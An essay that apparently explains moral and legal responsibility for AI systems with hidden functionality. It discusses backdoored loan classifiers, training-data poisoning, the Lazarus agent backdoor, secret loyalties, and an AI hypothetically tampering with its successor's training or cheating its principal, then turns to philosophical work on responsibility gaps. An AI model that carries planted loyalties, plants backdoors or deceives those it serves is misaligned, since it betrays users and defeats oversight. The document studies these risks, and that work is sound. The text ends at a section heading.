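# Who is responsible for an AI system's decisions when its developer may have hidden something in it

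## What hidden functionality is and who could have put it there

Hidden functionality in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is behaviour that someone deliberately built into the system and concealed from the people who use it or are subject to it. The idea comes from computer security, where people have long worried that a program may do something its buyer never asked for and does not know about. This worry is harder to settle with AI because companies and government offices now leave decisions to models that another organisation built, and because a model's behaviour comes from training on data, so nobody can check it by reading a list of instructions.

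When such a system makes a harmful decision, several parties may be responsible. The developer is the organisation that built or trained the system, and the deployer is the organisation that put it to use. Individuals inside the developer, or people outside both organisations, may have tampered with the system. Working out who is responsible takes moral philosophy and law as well as computer science, and often nobody knows for certain whether the system has anything hidden in it.

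### The bank and the contractor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using the example of a bank. The bank pays an outside contractor to train a loan classifier, a model that approves or refuses each application based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the finished model on applications it held back, comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. The model does well, and the bank starts using it.

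The contractor, however, has kept the ability to get any application approved by altering it very slightly. For example, the model might refuse an applicant who asks for 20,000 dollars but approve the same applicant for 20,013. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine the contractor selling this as an illicit "profile-cleaning" service. Hidden functionality that a particular input or condition switches on is usually called a backdoor, and the input or condition is called its trigger.

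The classifier h gives each application x the answer +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The contractor holds a secret key that lets it turn x into a slightly altered copy x′ that gets the opposite answer, so h(x′) = −h(x). To anyone without the key, h looks like a classifier that an honest contractor trained.

The bank's test was sound. It measured accuracy on the sort of application the bank expects to receive, and the model is accurate on those. If one ordinary application in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1 per cent chance of including even one that does (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01), and a single odd approval would look like an ordinary mistake.

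### Design and concealment

The contractor's backdoor is hidden functionality because someone designed it and someone concealed it. A model's other faults and features fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| | Did someone intend it? | Did someone conceal it? | What it could be in the bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | No | No | A slip in the code turns a blank income field into a very high income |
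| Undocumented feature | Yes | No | Engineers left in a test customer whom the system always approves |
| Bias learned from data | No | No | The model picked up a habit of refusing certain districts from past lending |
| Disclosed restriction | Yes | No | The contract states that the model refuses every loan above a ceiling |
| Hidden functionality | Yes | Yes | The model approves applications that the contractor has marked |

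Security specialists often use the term more broadly. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, and MITRE's *Hidden Functionality* defines it as any function that is undocumented, outside the specification and not accessible through an obvious command. GCVE's *Hidden Functionality*, an entry in a vulnerability database, reproduces the longer description, which includes "Easter eggs" (games that programmers hide in a product) and built-in accounts that make maintenance easier for developers. This broad definition suits security teams because an attacker can exploit a forgotten account as easily as a malicious one. It is less useful for assigning blame, which depends a good deal on what people intended and what they did not disclose.

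The difference between failing to mention something and concealing it can be small. A contractor that forgets to mention the test customer hasn't concealed it, but one that knowingly leaves it out when the bank asks for a list of exceptions has. A rule can also be concealed from some people and not others. If the contractor tells the bank about a rule and the bank keeps it from its applicants, the bank has joined in the concealment.

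Bias is harder to classify, because it counts as hidden functionality only if someone planted it, and a planted bias can look the same from outside as a learned one. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers ran 5,757 trials in which eight advanced models from different laboratories made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The recommendations favoured the personal interests of the chief executive the model reported to, although nobody had instructed the models to favour anyone. No one designed that bias, so it is not hidden functionality. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) do count deliberately instilling a political bias as a way of subverting a model. They consider it the least worrying way, because the bias appears in every conversation on the subject and evaluators can find it by asking often enough.

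Even honestly trained classifiers commonly have weak spots where a tiny change to the input flips the answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. An applicant to the bank might find one by chance, but the contractor's backdoor key lets it flip the decision on any application it chooses.

Disclosed restrictions raise fewer difficulties, at least in principle. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, contrasts secret loyalties with open ones, such as a directive in the document setting out how a developer's model should behave. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with the open kind. For example, a bank that dislikes a limit in its contract can object or buy elsewhere.

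### Forms that exist and forms that are forecast

The simplest form is a hard-coded rule in the ordinary software around a model. The contractor's program might check each customer number against a short list before the model receives the application, and approve anyone on it. Rules like this are much older than modern AI. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running. Banerjee and Aarne cite that fraud, along with Theranos and Enron, as a warning about unaccountable executives.

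A more elaborate form of hidden functionality is a concealed standing instruction. A chatbot's operator can place a block of text, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and users normally never see it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, people noticed the instruction because it worked badly, and a better one might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

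A backdoor can also be in the model itself, in the numbers (weights) that training produces. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher outside the company, who calls himself "Pliny the Liberator", gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor that let users get round its safety guardrails. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that their technique, Lazarus, makes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

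The most general form is a secret loyalty, a model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls that person or group the principal and describes loyalties as narrow or broad in both activation and action. A model with narrow activation acts on its loyalty only after a password or some other signal, while one with broad activation looks for openings in every interaction. Narrow action means doing one fixed thing, and broad action means choosing whatever would best serve the principal in the circumstances. The bank's classifier could be loyal only in the narrow sense, since all it can do is approve or refuse. A general assistant that also drafted the bank's contracts and advised on its suppliers would have far more ways to act on a broad loyalty.

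In laboratory work from 2026 that the agenda summarises, Lamerton and Roger built narrow secret loyalties into Qwen-2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. The agenda lists as an open question whether current methods can produce the broad kind. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else, but expected that models might gain these in the near future. That judgement dates quickly because models keep changing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post from May 2026, sets three conditions that must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe, including that the principal can train the AI to be loyal. The most dramatic scenarios, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup, come from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025),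 which presents them as a forecast that depends on AI far more capable than the systems of that year.

Grok is again the closest example of a secret loyalty in a public product. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. If so, nobody designed the behavior, and it was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense.

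### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Hard-coded rules and system prompts are text. A reviewer may have trouble obtaining them, but anyone with the training can understand them once they are disclosed. After the South Africa episode, xAI published Grok's prompts so that the public could review them, which is a sensible remedy for hidden instructions.

Reading a neural network's weights would do little to reveal a backdoor in them. The network multiplies the numbers in a loan application by its weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. Nobody wrote the weights; training adjusted them a little at a time until the outputs fitted the examples. A rule such as "approve if the amount ends in 13" need not correspond to any single weight, and the weights that carry it may also help to assess income and address. A model with 13 billion parameters is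 modest by current standards, but a person who read one parameter every second would need about 400 years to get through them, and would still not know what the model does.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary software's code, whereas poisoned training examples become part of a model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace. Microsoft's researchers want weights to receive as much scrutiny as code, as TechRadar reported in *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. But people can't check weights by reading them, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible method can detect some backdoors.

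### Who could be behind a plant

In the bank's case the culprit is the contractor, but the contractor is a company, so someone in it must have planted the hidden functionality. It may have been the firm's leadership. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. It may also have been an insider, someone at the developer who acts without its authority. Engineers who handle the training data and the weights every day have the means, and they attract less attention than an executive would. xAI attributed both the South Africa instruction and an earlier one, from February 2025, to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, to employees acting on their own.

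Researchers disagree about who poses the greatest risk of planting hidden functionality. Forethought, a research organisation, ranks the leaders of AI projects first, especially where they have replaced their staff with obedient AI systems, because a chief executive could then have a secret loyalty built in without any other human knowing. Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first and rate insiders as moderately likely. The rankings differ largely because Forethought asks who could use very advanced AI to seize a country, while Banerjee and Aarne ask who would tamper with the AI that the American government relies on. Neither ranking applies easily to a loan model. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals who want money off their main list because they think ransomware earns more for less effort, but they are considering the most advanced general-purpose models, whereas a backdoor in a loan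 model could give criminals money directly.

An outsider can plant hidden functionality in a model by poisoning its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor that made them produce gibberish, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. A developer whose data is poisoned is a victim of the attack, but it also delivers the backdoor to users. Outsiders and insiders are not always easy to distinguish, since companies often buy training data from contractors whom an adversary could infiltrate.

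Finally, someone may alter the model after its developer has finished with it. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study of backdoored models, note that individuals uploaded most of these models and that users have downloaded some of them millions of times. They do not allege that any contains a backdoor, but they ask how a user could tell. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, of Microsoft's security staff, warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that companies face the same exposure through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Banerjee and Aarne had treated direct tampering with weights as a lesser worry because crude alterations are easy to spot, but the Lazarus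 demonstration casts some doubt on that ranking. If the bank's contractor started from a downloaded model, the backdoor could be older than the contract, and the contractor could be as unaware of it as the bank.

Banerjee and Aarne add that an AI system with its own aims could also plant hidden functionality by tampering with its successor's training. They thought the models of the time probably could not do this.

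### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

People use "responsible" in at least three senses, and when someone plants a backdoor, each kind of responsibility can fall on a different party. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood, and the clerk who types 20,013 into the bank's system is part of the cause of the crooked loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from moral responsibility, which requires a person to stand in the right relation to her actions and their consequences before others can hold her to account. The clerk, who typed what the customer wrote, does not stand in that relation to the loan. Legal responsibility concerns who is liable and who must compensate the people harmed. It can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when the law makes a manufacturer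 pay for a defect it took every care to avoid.

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary and together they are sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what her act would bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that writers on the subject mostly use "knowledge" to mean awareness, or simply true belief.

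An executive who orders the backdoor meets both conditions, control and knowledge, and so does a rogue engineer who builds one in secret. The bank's manager is a less clear case. She could have declined to use the model, so she controlled whether the bank deployed it. But she didn't know about the backdoor, and it seems odd to say she controlled approvals that she couldn't tell from honest ones. Most philosophers keep the two conditions separate and would say that she had control but lacked knowledge. A minority, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, treat knowledge as part of control, and on their view she may have lacked both.

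The manager's ignorance may not excuse her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people tend to excuse someone who could not have known that her actions would lead to harm, but that standard is hard to meet. A manager who questioned the contractor, ran sensible tests and received false answers comes much closer to meeting it than one who never asked where the model came from. The same standard applies to the contractor's leaders if an insider or a stranger planted the hidden functionality. They did not know about it, but they decided who could touch the weights and whether anyone checked the data. If neither they nor the manager should have known, and nobody can find whoever planted the hidden functionality, the harm begins to look like what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly ought to answer for the harm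 but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

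## Whether deliberate design closes the responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap in AI dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines which learn would sometimes cause harm for which nobody could justly be held responsible. He was thinking of machines whose makers meant no harm. If a machine has hidden functionality, somebody wanted it to behave as it does, so part of his argument no longer applies.

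### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual sets out what a machine will do, and an operator who relies on it takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. For something as simple as a candle, common knowledge replaces the manual. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man's knowledge of candles gave him no control over the explosion.

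The argument about learning machines then runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in the light of them.
2. The maker or operator of a machine meets this requirement only as far as she can predict and steer what the machine does.
3. A learning machine acts on rules that it acquired from data or experience, and neither its maker nor its operator can predict or steer its particular actions.
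4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Even a mathematical proof that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time wouldn't predict what it will do on a given afternoon. Matthias adds that society can't simply give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs.

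The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which rests on two facts about learning machines. First, some of them, like the lift, keep changing in use. Second, nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so its maker has to infer it by trying out inputs. Only the second fact applies to the bank's loan classifier, which stopped learning before the contractor delivered it. The contractor therefore had more control than the lift's manufacturer, because the model it tested is the one the bank runs. Matthias would answer that good test results are only statistical and don't rule out a particular mistake.

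He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did. Many of his critics have since focused on responsibility for the sale.

### What changes when someone plants the behaviour

Matthias contrasts the maker of a learning system with an older figure, the "coder", who writes a program line by line, can explain every step and is rightly responsible for anything that goes wrong. A contractor that plants a backdoor is in the coder's position for the decisions the backdoor produces. It chose the trigger and the result, and it holds the key that flips the answer. It can't read the weights any better than the bank can, but it doesn't need to, just as a poisoner doesn't need to know how a poison kills to be responsible for the death. So the third premise is false of the contractor,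 and the argument for a gap fails.

Someone who plants a trigger need not foresee each decision it changes to be responsible for it. A person who cuts a car's brake line is responsible for the crash without knowing on which bend it will happen. If the trigger turns up by chance in one application in a million, as supposed earlier, and the bank handles three million a year, about three applicants a year will get the wrong answer. The contractor didn't choose those applicants, but it knew, or should have known, that some people would be affected.

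The argument for a responsibility gap fails only for decisions that the backdoor causes. If the same model misjudges a self-employed applicant for reasons unconnected with the backdoor, the contractor is in the same position as the lift's manufacturer. The contractor can therefore be plainly responsible for some of the model's decisions while perhaps nobody is responsible for others.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible for what a system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't predict its movements, but she is responsible because she took no care, and her responsibility would be even clearer if she had wanted the injuries. Gaps can therefore arise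 only where the harm is due to neither carelessness nor malice, which Königs thinks even philosophers who take gaps seriously could accept. He finds that they haven't said what other kind of conduct the machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), rejects this restriction. He argues that once a robot truly makes its own decisions, those decisions no longer trace back to its builder, whether the builder was Disney or the Taliban. But he also holds that if anyone can prove a manufacturer had some input into a particular action, the robot was not truly autonomous. A backdoor is that kind of input, so on his view the bank's model leaves no responsibility gap either.

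A broad secret loyalty is a harder case, because the contractor sets the aim but not the method. Suppose the contractor also supplies an assistant that negotiates with the bank's suppliers and is secretly loyal to the contractor, and the assistant finds a way of cheating the bank that nobody at the contractor had thought of. People who tell a subordinate to get the money and not to trouble them with the details are responsible for what the subordinate does, at least within the range of things they could expect. Champagne could say that the assistant's own choice broke the link between the contractor and the fraud, but there is good reason to think he is wrong, because anyone could then escape blame for a fraud by handing it to a sufficiently inventive machine.

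### Responsible but unproven

If the contractor planted the behaviour, somebody is responsible, but the bank lacks proof. Matthias's article describes a different problem, in which responsibility is absent because nobody meets the conditions for it, so even a perfect investigation would find no one. Responsibility is unprovable when somebody does meet the conditions but other people can't get the evidence to show it. Both problems can end with nobody answering for the harm. An unsolved burglary isn't called a responsibility gap, because the burglar is responsible even if nobody can prove who it was.

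The standard definition of a responsibility gap supports the distinction between a gap and missing information. Da Silva's survey of the literature, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), describes a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign to people and the amount that strong intuitions demand. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap if everyone took reasonable precautions, because it would be unreasonable to expect a culprit. A better candidate is the ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. The inquiry had a good deal of information, and the individuals' faults still didn't seem to add up to the disaster. With a planted backdoor, the theories can easily assign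 full responsibility to whoever planted it, but the information needed to do so is missing.

Writers on AI sometimes fail to distinguish between cases where no one is responsible and cases where the responsible person is unknown. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents and concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. It lists four reasons an agent may depart from its user's instructions: misalignment, hallucination, error and prompt injection, in which an outsider slips instructions into material that the agent reads. The first three may well have no author, but whoever wrote an injected instruction meets both the control condition and the knowledge condition, even if the police never identify that person.

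*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses this point more directly. It describes agents that malicious operators deploy on purpose, such as a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims at once. Each victim sees only an invented persona and has no direct way to connect it to the operator. The paper rightly treats this as a problem of tracing the agent to its operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise considers accountability hardest to establish when no human owner can be found.

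The scam victim doesn't know who cheated her. The bank knows who made its model, but it doesn't know whether anyone at the contractor did anything wrong. A data science manager interviewed for *No One to Blame*, a study of how accountability for AI fails (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), said it is difficult to understand whether an algorithm learned a behaviour on its own "or whether the organization intervened".

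*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective as philosophers now use it, and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Whichever terms are used, cases where nobody is responsible need different remedies from cases where somebody is responsible but it can't be proven. If nobody is responsible, a society can stop using the machine, share the cost through insurance or change its rules about who pays. Better records won't help, because there is no responsible person to identify. If responsibility is only unproven, somebody benefits from the lack of proof and has a reason to preserve it, but a saved email or a former employee's account may settle the matter years later.

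### "The model learned it"

A developer that faces questions about a suspicious run of loan decisions has a convenient answer available, which is that the model learned to do it. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), offer a way of judging such answers. They compare using a technology to obscure one's responsibility with passing illicit cash through an honest business, and call it agency laundering. A person or organisation does it when all of the following hold:

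1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It arranges for something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, to play a part in causing those decisions.
3. It presents that thing, openly or by implication, as neutral, relevant, reliable or the like.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for things for which it is responsible.

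Rubel and colleagues introduce the idea with a university department whose chair wants to abolish "phlogiston studies". She has the power to do so but wants to avoid angering the phlogistologists, so she hands the decision to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogistologists complain, she replies that the committee decided. The fifth condition distinguishes this case from a second version, in which almost everyone in the department opposes the subject, so any committee would abolish it, and the chair delegates because she believes in departmental democracy. She still knows how the vote will go, but the delegation is not a sham, and she only owes an explanation of why she delegated.

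The contractor that planted a backdoor resembles the chair with the packed committee. It is responsible for the quality of what it sells, lets the model make the decisions, and vouches for the model with accuracy figures. If it then says "the model learned it", it hides its own part and withholds the explanation it owes of why it trained the model that way. The statement may even be literally true, since training put the backdoor into the weights, and that makes it more useful to the contractor than an outright lie.

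An innocent developer can launder its agency too. In 2017 reporters from the news organisation ProPublica found they could target advertisements at a group called "Jew hater", which Facebook's software had generated from users' profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, said that Facebook had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true, but they still call it laundering because it drew attention away from Facebook's decision to sell advertising through a system that hardly anyone supervised. They take a similar view of a manufacturer that sells a learning toy without testing it fully. If the toy injures a child, the manufacturer launders its agency when it uses Matthias's argument as an excuse, pleading that it could not have anticipated the injury because machine learning is opaque.

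This goes too far if it covers every developer that cites its model's opacity as an excuse. Suppose an honest contractor says that the model learned the pattern, then hands over the training data and test results and explains why it thought the tests were enough. It has accounted for what it did, much as the democratic chair could. A contractor launders its agency when it stops at "the model learned it". But the bank can't use the definition to find out whether its contractor is doing this, because what counts as an adequate account depends on what the contractor actually did. If one engineer planted the backdoor and told nobody, the contractor's spokesman may sincerely say "the model learned it", and the engineer is then laundering his agency through his employer as well as through the model.

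Excuses of this kind are familiar in the industry. Nguyen and colleagues combined 15 academic papers with interviews of 27 AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 who study technology's social effects) and sorted the obstacles to accountability into 20 themes. In one theme, blame deflection, companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to move blame onto users, other companies or the AI itself. It came up in 20 passages from the papers and 13 from the interviews. One engineer imagined Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure and thought AI developers could reason similarly: "I am just using someone else's component." Another theme, describing AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, appeared 27 times in the papers but only four times in the interviews. The researchers suspect that practitioners either don't notice this kind of talk or take it for granted. One interviewee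 called exploiting such conditions "accountability washing".

The study doesn't show how common any of this is. The researchers reused interviews from a broader project, one of them coded every transcript, and they state that their counts don't measure prevalence. The study also doesn't show that any company has used such an excuse to cover up something it hid in a system. It does show that the excuses are well enough established that someone who had hidden something could use one without attracting attention.

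Nguyen and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. Their main example doesn't fully support this. An AI agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library, and for more than a week nobody could identify the agent's operator. That is a serious failure, but the agent had an operator all along, so it seems someone was responsible and simply hadn't been traced yet. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Matthias himself thought closing the gap meant tackling powerful firms like Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

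### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it affected. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

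Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every precaution but runs over a child through bad luck. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They may ask him to acknowledge his part, describe what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, even if the failure was justified, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which after an accident includes answering for it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as conclusive proof.

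In the bank's case, many people are answerable: the engineers who trained the model, whoever supplied the data, the testers, the contractor's managers and the bank's own manager. Each contributed to the decisions and had some obligation to guard against bad ones. Having more people involved doesn't make any of them less responsible, a point on which Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. But it does create a dilemma, because in practice nobody can hold all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

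People may ordinarily treat responsibility more like a pie, where a larger share for one person leaves less for others. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated how far a human user, an AI and a developer had each caused a harm. Adding the developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. This doesn't refute Zimmerman, whose claim is about what people deserve, but it suggests that a guilty party benefits from having other humans in the story.

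Critics may object that answerability is not real responsibility, or that it still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, blame serves little further purpose, although it may be appropriate if the inquiry finds somebody at fault. This reply is plausible for accidents but harder to defend for a planted backdoor, because the practice depends on sincere answers. An honest engineer will say that she did her best and knew nothing of any backdoor, and the planter will say the same. Each additional person who owes an answer adds another truthful denial, which makes the false one harder to identify. But questioning more people also gives the bank more chances to find someone who contradicts the planter's story.

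### Two models with the same weights

In a hypothetical case, two contractors each train a loan classifier for a different bank. A high-interest lender bribes an engineer at the first contractor to send it customers. He takes the records of loans to one housing estate, all of them repaid, and marks them as defaults. At the second contractor, a clerk merges two spreadsheets badly and marks the same loans as defaults by accident. The two training files are now identical. If both contractors use the same training program with the same random starting numbers, the finished models will have the same weights and turn down the same people from the estate, although only the first model contains hidden functionality.

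| | Corrupted on purpose | Corrupted by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No gap, since the engineer chose and foresaw the refusals | A gap, since nobody chose or foresaw them |
| Königs | No gap, because of the malice | A gap only if nobody was careless |
| Rubel and colleagues | "The model learned it" launders the engineer's agency | The same words launder the contractor's agency if it offers no further account |
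| Kiener | Everyone who contributed must answer, and the engineer is also to blame | Everyone who contributed must answer, and blame depends on what the inquiry finds |

All four treat the two cases differently, but none of the differences can be found in the weights, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. The accidental case is also less of a gap than it first appears. Somebody could have compared the training file with the bank's repayment records, and a supervisor who skipped that check was probably careless. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue more generally, in *The risks of autonomous machines*, that harms by autonomous machines are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators and others like them, so no gap remains. But skipping a check seems a small fault compared with the harm of shutting a whole estate out of affordable credit. Since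 Da Silva measures gaps by amount, some of this mismatch between fault and harm could remain even after the supervisor has taken her share of the blame.

A nurse who lives on the estate might find all of this irrelevant. Whichever bank she applied to refused her a loan she would have repaid, so she borrowed elsewhere and paid 2,000 dollars more in interest. She can't tell which kind of model was used, and either way she needs the bank to correct its records, explain the refusal and reimburse the 2,000 dollars. If her position is the same in both cases, it is hard to see why so much should depend on what the engineer intended.

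The nurse is right about compensation. Königs separates blame from what he calls moral liability, a duty to compensate the victim for damage one has caused. Neither that duty nor Kiener's duty to answer requires a finding of fault. Which party should pay is partly a legal question, but the nurse has an equally good claim to be paid by someone in both cases.

Blame, apology and punishment are different because they depend on what a person meant by an act as well as the harm it did. The engineer deliberately betrayed the nurse to a lender, so she has reason to resent him in a way that would be unfair to the clerk, who was careless with a spreadsheet. Philosophers call resentment, gratitude and similar responses to other people's conduct reactive attitudes. How much these should count in a theory of responsibility is an old question, and Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*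 that it is still one of the main issues in the debate about gaps. An apology also has to fit the wrong. If the first contractor believes its model went wrong by accident and apologises for poor checking, it has apologised for something that didn't happen, and it still owes the nurse an apology for what did. Punishment depends on intent too, so the engineer may deserve prison even if better software is a more suitable response to the clerk's mistake.

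The nurse's position also differs somewhat between the two cases. The high-interest lender still wants customers, and an engineer who has taken one bribe may take another, so he poses a risk to the nurse and her neighbours that the clerk doesn't.

People may not distinguish between developers' states of mind as finely as this reply assumes. In the experiments on causality, participants judged a developer that had ignored its safety tests for profit much as they judged one that had never run any. But neither developer wanted the harm, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to malice. A bigger problem for the reply is that the nurse can't resent the engineer for what he did until someone finds out about it. A bank that treated every such case as an accident could repay her in full and leave him in his job.

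## Whether the system itself can be blamed for aims planted in it

Until someone finds out about the engineer, the model is the only visible culprit, so people may ask whether it deserves blame. The loan classifier is a poor candidate for blame because it has no aims. An AI agent that plans, weighs its options and works for the contractor's benefit is a better one. But if such an agent cheated the bank, one could object that the aim behind the fraud was not its own because someone else planted it.

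Philosophers have long argued about similar cases involving humans. In these "manipulation cases", someone has secretly arranged another person's desires or habits of reasoning.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Most manipulation cases come from the debate about free will and determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could be responsible for their actions even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. For someone to be responsible, compatibilists typically require that she act on desires she endorses and that her thinking respond to reasons. Incompatibilists therefore look for cases where someone meets these conditions but still doesn't seem responsible.

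The philosopher Derk Pereboom's candidate is Professor Plum, who decides to kill a man called White for selfish reasons. Pereboom's four-case argument gives the decision four different origins:

1. Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain by remote control press a button just before he thinks about White. They know this will make his reasoning selfish enough that he will decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would reach this decision in these circumstances.
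3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He has the same tendencies, but nobody manipulated him.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case, which would be true of everyone in a deterministic world.

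Compatibilists have objected that the button takes away Plum's ability to reason, in which case his innocence would prove little. Pereboom answers this in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* by supposing that it takes exactly 15 units of selfishness to make Plum kill, and that the neuroscientists supply no more because the units are expensive. If Plum had just received a generous pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared White. His urge to kill is therefore not irresistible, and his reasoning still responds to his circumstances.

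Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves the interference back to before the person exists. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do what is needed to bring the event about. The argument then runs:

1. Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him.
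2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes Ernie from anyone else in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

The first premise, that Plum and Ernie are not responsible, matters more for an AI system than the conclusion does. If the premise is true, a system with a planted aim presumably isn't responsible either, however well it reasons.

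### Accepting the blame or pointing to the past

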